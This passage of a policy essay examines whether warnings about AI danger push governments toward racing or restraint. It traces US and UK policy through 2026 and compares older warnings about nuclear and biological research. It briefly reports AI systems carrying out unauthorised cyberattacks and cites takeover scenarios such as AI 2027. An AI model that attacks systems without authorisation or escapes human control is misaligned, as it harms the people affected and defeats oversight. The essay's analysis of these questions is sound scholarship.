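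After hearing that AI could escape human control, Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. He put no limit on what companies could build and said he would not rush to regulate. His government also tripled its planned spending on supercomputers for AI research to £300 million. The computers were partly for safety research, and £300 million is far too little to enter a race for superintelligence.

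Futerman counts the institute as an example of the existential risk route at low awakeness. Britain's response is weaker evidence about what a superpower would do. Britain's leading AI lab belonged to Google, so Sunak had little chance of building superintelligence first and could gain prestige by leading on safety.

The emphasis on danger did not last. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

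American states have gone further than Britain in turning warnings into law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. In 2025 he signed a milder bill, which requires the biggest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law. These duties may take companies some time, but none of them limits how powerful a model can become. California's law also includes plans for a public computing cluster to help researchers and start-ups build AI.

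State laws are a poor test of Landau-Taylor's forecast, which is about a government with a military. States have no armies or foreign policy, so their officials can hear that AI is powerful without having any race to join. The federal government soon opposed the state laws. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, President Donald Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

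### Messages about power and rivals

The most influential writing on AGI in Washington in 2024 was about winning the race to build it. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an essay called "Situational Awareness." He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that it would soon automate AI research and lead to superintelligence, and that the free world had to reach it before China. He expected the US government to take over the work in a national project.

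Aschenbrenner also warned that people might lose control of superintelligent AI. His solution was for America to get far enough ahead that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. His essay therefore combines a warning that AI could endanger whoever builds it with an argument for building it faster. Futerman uses the essay as his main example of how fear of AI can become part of the fear of a rival.

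Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to give leading AI companies long-term contracts. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Congress did not adopt the recommendation, but it matches a prediction Landau-Taylor made a couple of months after it was issued. It also resembles Aschenbrenner's proposal, though he may not have inspired it, since the commission's job is to worry about China.

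The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The plan was to cut regulation, build data centres quickly and sell American AI to allies. It also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of whether models could help someone build weapons. Futerman thinks the plan's race was a general contest for technological and economic leadership, well short of a struggle for national survival, so he doesn't believe Washington had entered the valley by then.

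"AI 2027" is a better test of how a warning about AI itself affects an official, because at least one very senior official said he had read it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It describes a race between America and China in which AI takes over its own development. In one ending, the race continues and a misaligned AI kills everyone, while in the other the Americans slow down in time.

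Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the danger required it. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese AI. He had read a warning about the danger AI poses to whoever builds it, but when asked about acting on that danger, he talked about the threat from a rival. His candid answer did not commit him to any policy, so it shows how he reasoned more than what he would do. Still, this is the reaction Karnofsky feared, and Vance had it after reading well past the warning's opening lines.

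### Washington in 2026

A new AI model changed federal policy more than any essay had. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise licensing, although by some reports an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

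The administration had argued about this for months. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one side as worried about cyberattacks and the other about safety reviews stifling innovation. A draft with a 90-day window seemed to have been abandoned after lobbying by Sacks, Elon Musk and others, according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Trump signed the shorter version within days. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats even this voluntary scheme as a break with earlier policy.

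Officials were responding mainly to the fear that criminals or hostile states would get hold of such a model. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reports that a national security memorandum from the same week began by calling AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. This is a message about AI's importance, and one might have expected it to lead straight to a crash programme.

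It first led to tighter control over who could use the models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could have the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reprint of the CNBC report, includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

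In this case, danger from rivals gave officials a reason to restrict AI as well as to build it. A model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous if a rival gets it, and the surest way to prevent that is to keep the model from most customers. The restrictions may have slowed the release of some models, but they did not stop companies from training the next ones. They also gave the government first access to the most powerful models, which could make officials more eager to have others like them.

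By September, people were also talking about danger from the models themselves. AI systems had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised, and the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. Trump rejected a slowdown. In mid-September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). A day later he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He told a technology conference by phone that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax", and near the end of the month he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

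On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The text allows for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

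The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". He endorsed the idea that the technology is immensely powerful but dismissed the idea that it might escape control. Karnofsky's friend made the same mistake, but Trump had heard a lot about the danger. When Douthat reminded him in a November interview that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump replied, according to Lautier's French account, that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was "not as real" as people claimed.

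Trump said in the same interview that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don’t have it, China’s going to have it." Sam Altman made the same argument to Musk about Google in 2015.

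Yet after a summit in Washington in late September, the two rivals also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence". Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports Beijing's favourable view of the talks.

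Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more guarded. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said that neither side should have illusions about their differences, and that the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, and added that "we have to be careful".

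At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the accord agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an external auditor by the end of the month and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the accord more substantial than it was in September, but it does not require any company to slow down.

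Congress was considering much stronger measures. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, the proposals got tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

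One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal centre that tests AI models limit how fast a company's systems gain capability and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It has a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the bill would still need to get past a president who says he doesn't want to slow down.

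### How the predictions have fared

Landau-Taylor was right that the US government would put public money into AI. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reproduces the official announcement of commitments from more than 15 agencies. The Energy Department's chief of staff called the mission "on par with" the Manhattan Project, according to MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, gave competition with China as a reason to move quickly.

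The comparison of the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project is mostly salesmanship. According to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, companies lead 19, and the largest project is a $60 million effort to build and run nuclear power plants more cheaply. Others are about rare earth metals, particle accelerators and space weather. By October the total was 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These projects use AI for science rather than trying to build AGI, though they give AI companies customers and data.

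The money is also small by the industry's standards. Basu reports that in September 2026 OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, about six times the sum announced for Genesis. Some of the federal money may not be new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) covers reports that Gil's office was diverting existing research funds to the mission, which Gil disputed.

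The government has also left AI research to private companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia as partners in Genesis, and these companies still decide what to train. The Defense Department has used its power against one of them by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued. The department would not shut out one of the country's leading AI labs if it were organising a national effort to build AGI as fast as possible.

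Landau-Taylor's forecast therefore looks right about the direction of federal spending and wrong, so far, about its scale and about who would control the research. He could fairly reply that he was describing a government that believed AI was too dangerous to leave to companies, and Trump has left it to companies. The forecast also doesn't easily explain the bills now in Congress, which lawmakers have proposed in response to danger but which contain no crash programme. If one of them became law and Washington used it to hold companies back, his claim about how the government always reacts would be hard to defend.

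Futerman's claim about which threats officials name fits the record better. Trump and Vance gave China as a reason not to slow down, while lawmakers who talked about AI systems that nobody could control proposed limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humanity could lose control of it.

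It is harder to find a government that is clearly in the valley. The US president's words suggest that he is deep in it, since he has renamed the technology "Super Intelligence" and says that whoever wins the race wins. But his administration approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which makes little sense if it thought national survival depended on getting to superintelligence first. It also started a dialogue with China that a government in a race for survival would probably have refused. The administration seems to care strongly about winning but to have only a vague idea of what the prize is, so Futerman's 2025 judgement that the US was in an ordinary technology race may still hold.

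Of his three routes, the one through general worries had advanced furthest by the end of 2026. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Like California's law, these measures came from places that are not competing in an AI race, but they can also directly obstruct the construction that larger models depend on, which California's law cannot.

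Futerman also predicted that an alarming incident would help only if people blamed the AI rather than whoever might misuse it. Mythos mainly raised fears of misuse, and officials responded by deciding who could have the model. The first bill to limit the growth of capabilities came after the later incidents, in which AI systems attacked computers without permission. This sequence fits his prediction, but an election came in between, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

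### Reasons to race that needed no advocate

American officials wanted to stay ahead of China in AI before many of them had heard of AI safety. China announced in 2017 that it planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in 2019, and a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in 2021 that America was not prepared to compete. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released and months before the letter calling for a pause. Officials would still have had military and commercial reasons to favour American AI without any talk of superintelligence.

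People from the movement played some part in this history. Landau-Taylor points to Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute and later rose through the American security establishment to lead the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in 2023 for work on AI governance. Some advocates support export controls because a larger American lead might leave more time for safety, while others prefer conciliation and a treaty. Those who press for controls may have helped make AI seem like a contest with China, even if their motive was fear of superintelligence.

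Lobbying explains several decisions better than either kind of message does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months persuading the administration before it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology. An official who cared about Nvidia's revenue and a trade deal would accept that argument more easily than one who believed Aschenbrenner.

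AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as seeing the industry as essential to global competition and a driver of the stock market, and neither view depends on a theory of AGI. The sharpest turn against China in late 2026 followed reports that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and it also had little to do with warnings about AI. After those reports, leaders of both parties backed tighter limits on chip exports.

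These explanations make it unlikely that advocates created Washington's wish to race, but advocates may still have strengthened it. Aschenbrenner gave officials a deadline and a reason to care about AGI in particular, and the commission's recommendation shows that someone in Washington was thinking in those terms. Without him, officials might have raced only for ordinary commercial AI. But Mythos would have impressed them in 2026 even if no one had written about superintelligence in 2024.

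The case for crediting advocates with governments' restraint has similar gaps. Britain's summit and the recent bills address dangers that advocates had described for years, and an idea like a limit on the growth of AI capabilities probably came from them. But in 2026 lawmakers were facing the unauthorised attacks and pleas from chief executives, and advocates had made much the same arguments before then with less success.

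### Restraint as a security policy

Some advocates have tried to use the fear of China as an argument for slowing down. "The Manhattan Trap," published by Katzke and Futerman in early 2025, starts from the race supporters' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. It argues that China would then have every reason to stop America from getting it, by war if necessary. A race would also leave little time to make AI controllable, and victory would give a few people in the winning government enough power to threaten democracy at home. The paper concludes that the race defeats its own purpose, because each of these dangers gets worse the more valuable superintelligence is.

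In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, first with cyberattacks and in the last resort with strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its own attempt to fail has little reason to start. Schmidt's commission had urged America to compete harder four years earlier, and the new strategy still includes competition in chips and military AI.

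Both arguments include a very strong importance message, because they describe AI to officials as extremely powerful. Their authors accept this because they are writing for people who already see AI as a contest, and they hope to change what those people think winning requires. In the terms of the simple models, the authors raise the prize for building alone but try to convince officials that they can't collect it.

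Futerman, who helped write one of these arguments, thinks they are fragile. MAIM depends on spies finding any secret project. It also depends on each side believing that the other would risk war to stop it, and China might not take superintelligence seriously enough to do so. An American official could decide that a data centre under a mountain was safe from attack, or fear that China had one that America could never reach. An official who held any of these beliefs would again have a reason to hurry. Doubt about decisive strategic advantage, which is controversial even among people who work on AI safety, has the same effect. An official who thinks a lead in AI would be useful but not decisive has no reason to expect China to go to war over it, and still has good reason to want the lead.

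The security argument can fail because of what China can detect or bomb, so someone who accepts only that argument may change their mind after the next intelligence report. The existential risk argument can also fail, but for other reasons.

Security officials have accepted limits on weapons before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences, so the approach isn't hopeless. Futerman thinks its supporters need to work out the practical details, above all how each side could verify that the other had stopped. Verification would help with every kind of message, because a leader who can see that a rival is holding back doesn't have to either trust him or race him. Bessent's stated aims for the US-China dialogue include warnings about incidents and shared testing methods, but no way for either country to check what the other is building.

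## What nuclear and biological research show about warnings and silence

Governments are still deciding what to do about AI, but historians already know what followed some older warnings about dangerous research. Physicists warned of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and tried to keep their results from their enemies. Biologists warned about their own experiments. It is hard to estimate what would have happened if these scientists had acted differently.

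### Einstein's letter and the British report

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release more than one new neutron, each of those could do the same, and the process would quickly release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

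In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy says Szilard hoped the patent would persuade the military to fund his research, but it didn't. The idea required a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and Wellerstein thinks people were perhaps right to see Szilard as "kind of a crank".

German chemists discovered the missing reaction, the fission of uranium, in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) began by saying that uranium might become "a new and important source of energy in the immediate future". According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, he also wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, that he believed the German government was supporting the research,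 and that America should do the same. The letter combined an importance message with a warning about a rival, and it urged Roosevelt to join the race.

Roosevelt took more than two months to meet the adviser who brought him the letter. When they met, he at first worried about the cost, but the next morning he agreed to act because he thought America could not risk Hitler being the only one with atomic bombs. But he set up only a small committee to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible. By early 1941, it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

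A British report had much more effect. In early 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* says they told the government because they were alarmed that German scientists might have the same idea. The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the question. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says the committee's report of July 1941 described a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years.

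The head of the American committee put the British reports in his safe and didn't show them to his members, according to the Nuclear Museum. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, discovered this when he visited and took the message to other American scientists. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, had already seen a draft, so it's hard to say how much Oliphant's visit mattered. Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, America spent about $15 million in the first three years, before it made a serious commitment, and $1.8 billion in the last three.

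Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter contributed to this. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the bomb would have come much later without it, since Roosevelt had already heard about fission and another part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee. He admits that his view is stronger than most historians'. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter "vital". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard that Grace wrote for the institute, reaches the same conclusion as Wellerstein. But Grace had interviewed him for the study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

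If Wellerstein is right, Einstein and Szilard's warning to Roosevelt did little to speed up the bomb. Frisch and Peierls were just as afraid of Germany as Szilard was, but their warning did much more. Einstein's letter said that a bomb was conceivable, while the MAUD Committee, set up in response to Frisch and Peierls, said how it could be built and by when. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which states race more readily when they are confident that the technology will work.

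The warnings were also wrong about the rival. Germany never came close to building a bomb.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television. He said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. He was warning Americans about their enemies, but those enemies could also watch the broadcast.

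In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief about biological and chemical weapons. He said al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent remarks about how easy they were to make. An American journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reprints it and suggests that by "the enemy" al-Zawahiri may have meant Cohen. Writers on information hazards cite the message as an example of an attention hazard. It is unusually direct evidence because al-Zawahiri, for whom the warnings were not intended, described their effect himself.

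Al-Zawahiri may have overstated the influence of the American warnings. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested in such weapons after a Japanese cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) also describes a longstanding ambition to acquire them. The American warnings probably did more to direct this ambition towards germs than to create it, which is the kind of narrowing that Bostrom worried about.

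The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and it failed. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Qaeda abandoned his successor's laboratory after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The claim that these weapons were easy to make had attracted al-Zawahiri, but it was false for al-Qaeda. The group may even have wasted time because of the warnings, though nobody could have relied on that.

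A warning about mass death could only make the weapon more attractive to al-Zawahiri, because he wanted to kill people. In the simple models' terms, Cohen's warning raised the prize. Warnings that AI will help terrorists could backfire in the same way, but warnings that AI will escape everyone's control are much less likely to, since few people want that.

### Szilard's attempt at silence

Before he turned to Roosevelt, Szilard had tried to keep the dangerous results secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share them only with each other. His British colleagues found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that when Szilard tried again in 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction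 was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that physicists might agree to withhold their results and that he would send a cable if they did. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publishing it.

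Szilard and his friends then proposed a better plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. Several leading British and American physicists agreed. Niels Bohr went along with it too, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results secret.

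Joliot refused to withhold his results. His team believed in open science and expected nuclear power to come long before nuclear weapons. They also feared that if they held back, others would publish first and they would lose the funding they needed. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were pushing the plan, and they could hardly believe everyone would stick to it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases, which was high enough for a chain reaction. Szilard later blamed the plan's failure on "the negative attitude of certain French laboratories".

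A week after the April paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a nuclear project. MIRI says the French publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. That may be too strong, because the discovery of fission was already public. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. But measuring the neutrons was harder than thinking of the idea, and Weart says only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The French had imagined that scientists everywhere were close behind them, and might have been more willing to wait if they had known how few competitors they had.

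Physicists achieved fairly complete secrecy the following year. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and they didn't publish the result. German researchers gave up on carbon after a misleading measurement, so the secrecy may have kept them from correcting a serious mistake. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

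Szilard's campaign is better evidence for withholding technical results than for withholding warnings. To ask for silence, he had to tell each physicist that a bomb might be possible. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign got physicists thinking about weapons even though it failed. The campaign also led to a system for reviewing papers before publication, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Szilard took a smaller risk than someone who warns the public, because he wrote mainly to experts who were likely to work out the danger anyway.

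### The articles that disappeared

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. This account comes from *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, on the popular science site Scientific Russia. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* confirms the letter but doesn't mention the missing articles. It quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

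It isn't clear that Stalin ever saw the letter, and he had other sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, intelligence about foreign programmes led the Soviet Union to resume the research it had suspended. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, also gives Soviet scientists some credit. The programme would therefore probably have started at about the same time even if Western journals had kept printing nuclear papers and Flerov had noticed nothing.

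One of the leaks came from a warning. British officials were secretly discussing the MAUD Report and the possibility of a German bomb. The Department of Energy says these discussions probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to Britain's own atomic bomb programme.

Even then, the Soviet programme stayed small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, by Ord's count. Kurchatov was still pleading with the head of the secret police for more support after that. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after America had destroyed Hiroshima. The bomb persuaded him when Flerov and Stalin's spies had not, much as Claude Mythos Preview later persuaded officials in Washington.

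Flerov could learn something from the missing articles because he was an expert who knew what should have been published. A politician who had never heard of fission would not have noticed their absence. AI companies that suddenly stopped publishing could give a similar signal to rival researchers. Advocates who stop warning the public reveal much less, because the companies keep advertising their products.

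### Asilomar and human cloning

Biologists in the 1970s restrained themselves more successfully. They had learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and to keep forbidding some experiments.

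Berg warned researchers of a danger to themselves, because an escaped microbe would probably infect people in the laboratory first. His letter reached the small group who could do the experiments, many of whom depended on public grants, and they seem to have observed the pause. Without the letter, some would presumably have gone ahead at once, though universities or governments might have stepped in later. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research for several months in 1976, even with the new rules in place.

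The pause lasted about seven months and did not hold the field back for long. Investors and scientists founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that would try to use genetic engineering to make biological weapons. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but their government believed it was competing with America and had no reason to stop because of a warning about laboratory safety.

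Countries have also held back from cloning people. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments banned human reproductive cloning. Grace lists cloning and the genetic modification of people among the valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed. To her knowledge, countries barely pursue genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

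Human cloning shows that people can hold back from a technology that doesn't threaten its developers. The main objections were moral, and the physical danger was to the child and the mother. But cloning was easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most people who want children have better ways to have them. Even if nobody had objected, few people would probably have cloned themselves by now.

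Grace's list also includes nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She says she is only guessing that the technologies have substantial economic value, and the list doesn't separate the effect of warnings from the effects of cost or technical difficulty. But the list makes it hard to argue that people always develop a technology as fast as they can.

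Grace makes a similar point about penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She takes this as evidence that economic incentives are weaker than people think. It also supports the worry about importance messages, because someone who had drawn attention to penicillin's value during those 11 years might have brought the drug forward by years.

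### What separates the cases

| Warning | Danger to the builder? | Rival in view? | How the prize looked | Who heard it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | No | Barely | Huge but speculative | British officials | Almost nothing |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | No | Germany | Huge but uncertain | Roosevelt | A small committee |
| MAUD Report, 1941 | No | Germany | Huge and about two years away | Bush and Roosevelt | The Manhattan Project |
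| Flerov's letter, 1942 | No | America and Britain | Huge | Perhaps Stalin | A small programme, mostly because of spies |
| Cohen's bag of sugar, 1997 | No | America, for al-Qaeda | Deadly and cheap | Al-Qaeda, by accident | A small programme that failed |
| Berg's letter, 1974 | Yes | No | Mostly scientific | The researchers themselves | A pause, then safety rules |
| Objections to cloning, from 1997 | No | No | Small | Governments and the public | Bans |

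Warnings led to restraint only when nobody saw a rival, but in those cases the potential gains also looked smallest or least connected to money and power. Either factor could explain the restraint, and seven cases are too few to separate them. Of the five warnings that did not lead to restraint, four were followed by a programme, though in most of those cases the warning was probably not the main cause.

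The Manhattan Project is a test of what builders do when they have a rival and the technology also endangers them. In 1942 some of its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, which Ord treats as an early example of a possible existential risk. They used physics they already understood to calculate that this would almost certainly not happen, and continued. Nobody can do the same calculation for a superintelligent AI, so an AI company's leaders might stop because they can't rule out disaster, or continue because nobody can prove that it will happen.

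Fear of a rival also led people to reject a warning from Bush, who had done the most to get the bomb programme going. During the war, he pressed the secretary of war to accept international control of atomic weapons, under which America would give up its bombs. In September 1945 he warned President Truman that secret competition could lead to "a very unhappy world". Wellerstein says that even military men commonly supported international control at first, and that people abandoned the idea as relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Bush was an insider with an excellent record, and his listeners understood the weapon well, so neither a lack of standing nor a vague message explains why he failed.

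These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember warnings that came before something dramatic. Historians would probably have forgotten Szilard's patent if nobody had discovered fission a few years later, and there may be hundreds of similar warnings that led to nothing. Including them would make warnings look less effective at either speeding technology up or slowing it down.

Most of the examples are weapons, which governments buy in secret and can't sell to the public. Ord cautions that companies may play a larger part in developing new technologies, and that the world is no longer on the brink of total war, as it was in 1939. Recombinant DNA is a closer comparison to AI because it became a profitable industry, but Berg's group published its letter two years before Genentech existed. AI companies already have products, customers and investors who expect a return, so they would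 lose far more from a seven-month pause than Berg's colleagues did.

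## What surveys and experiments show about each message

Researchers can give different messages to similar groups of people and compare what they say afterwards, whereas historians can't observe what would have happened without Einstein's 1939 letter. If researchers assign the messages at random, they can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the messages. Few experiments have tested the argument about importance and risk this way, and most of them recruited members of the public, who rarely build or fund AI.

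### An early test of arms race messages

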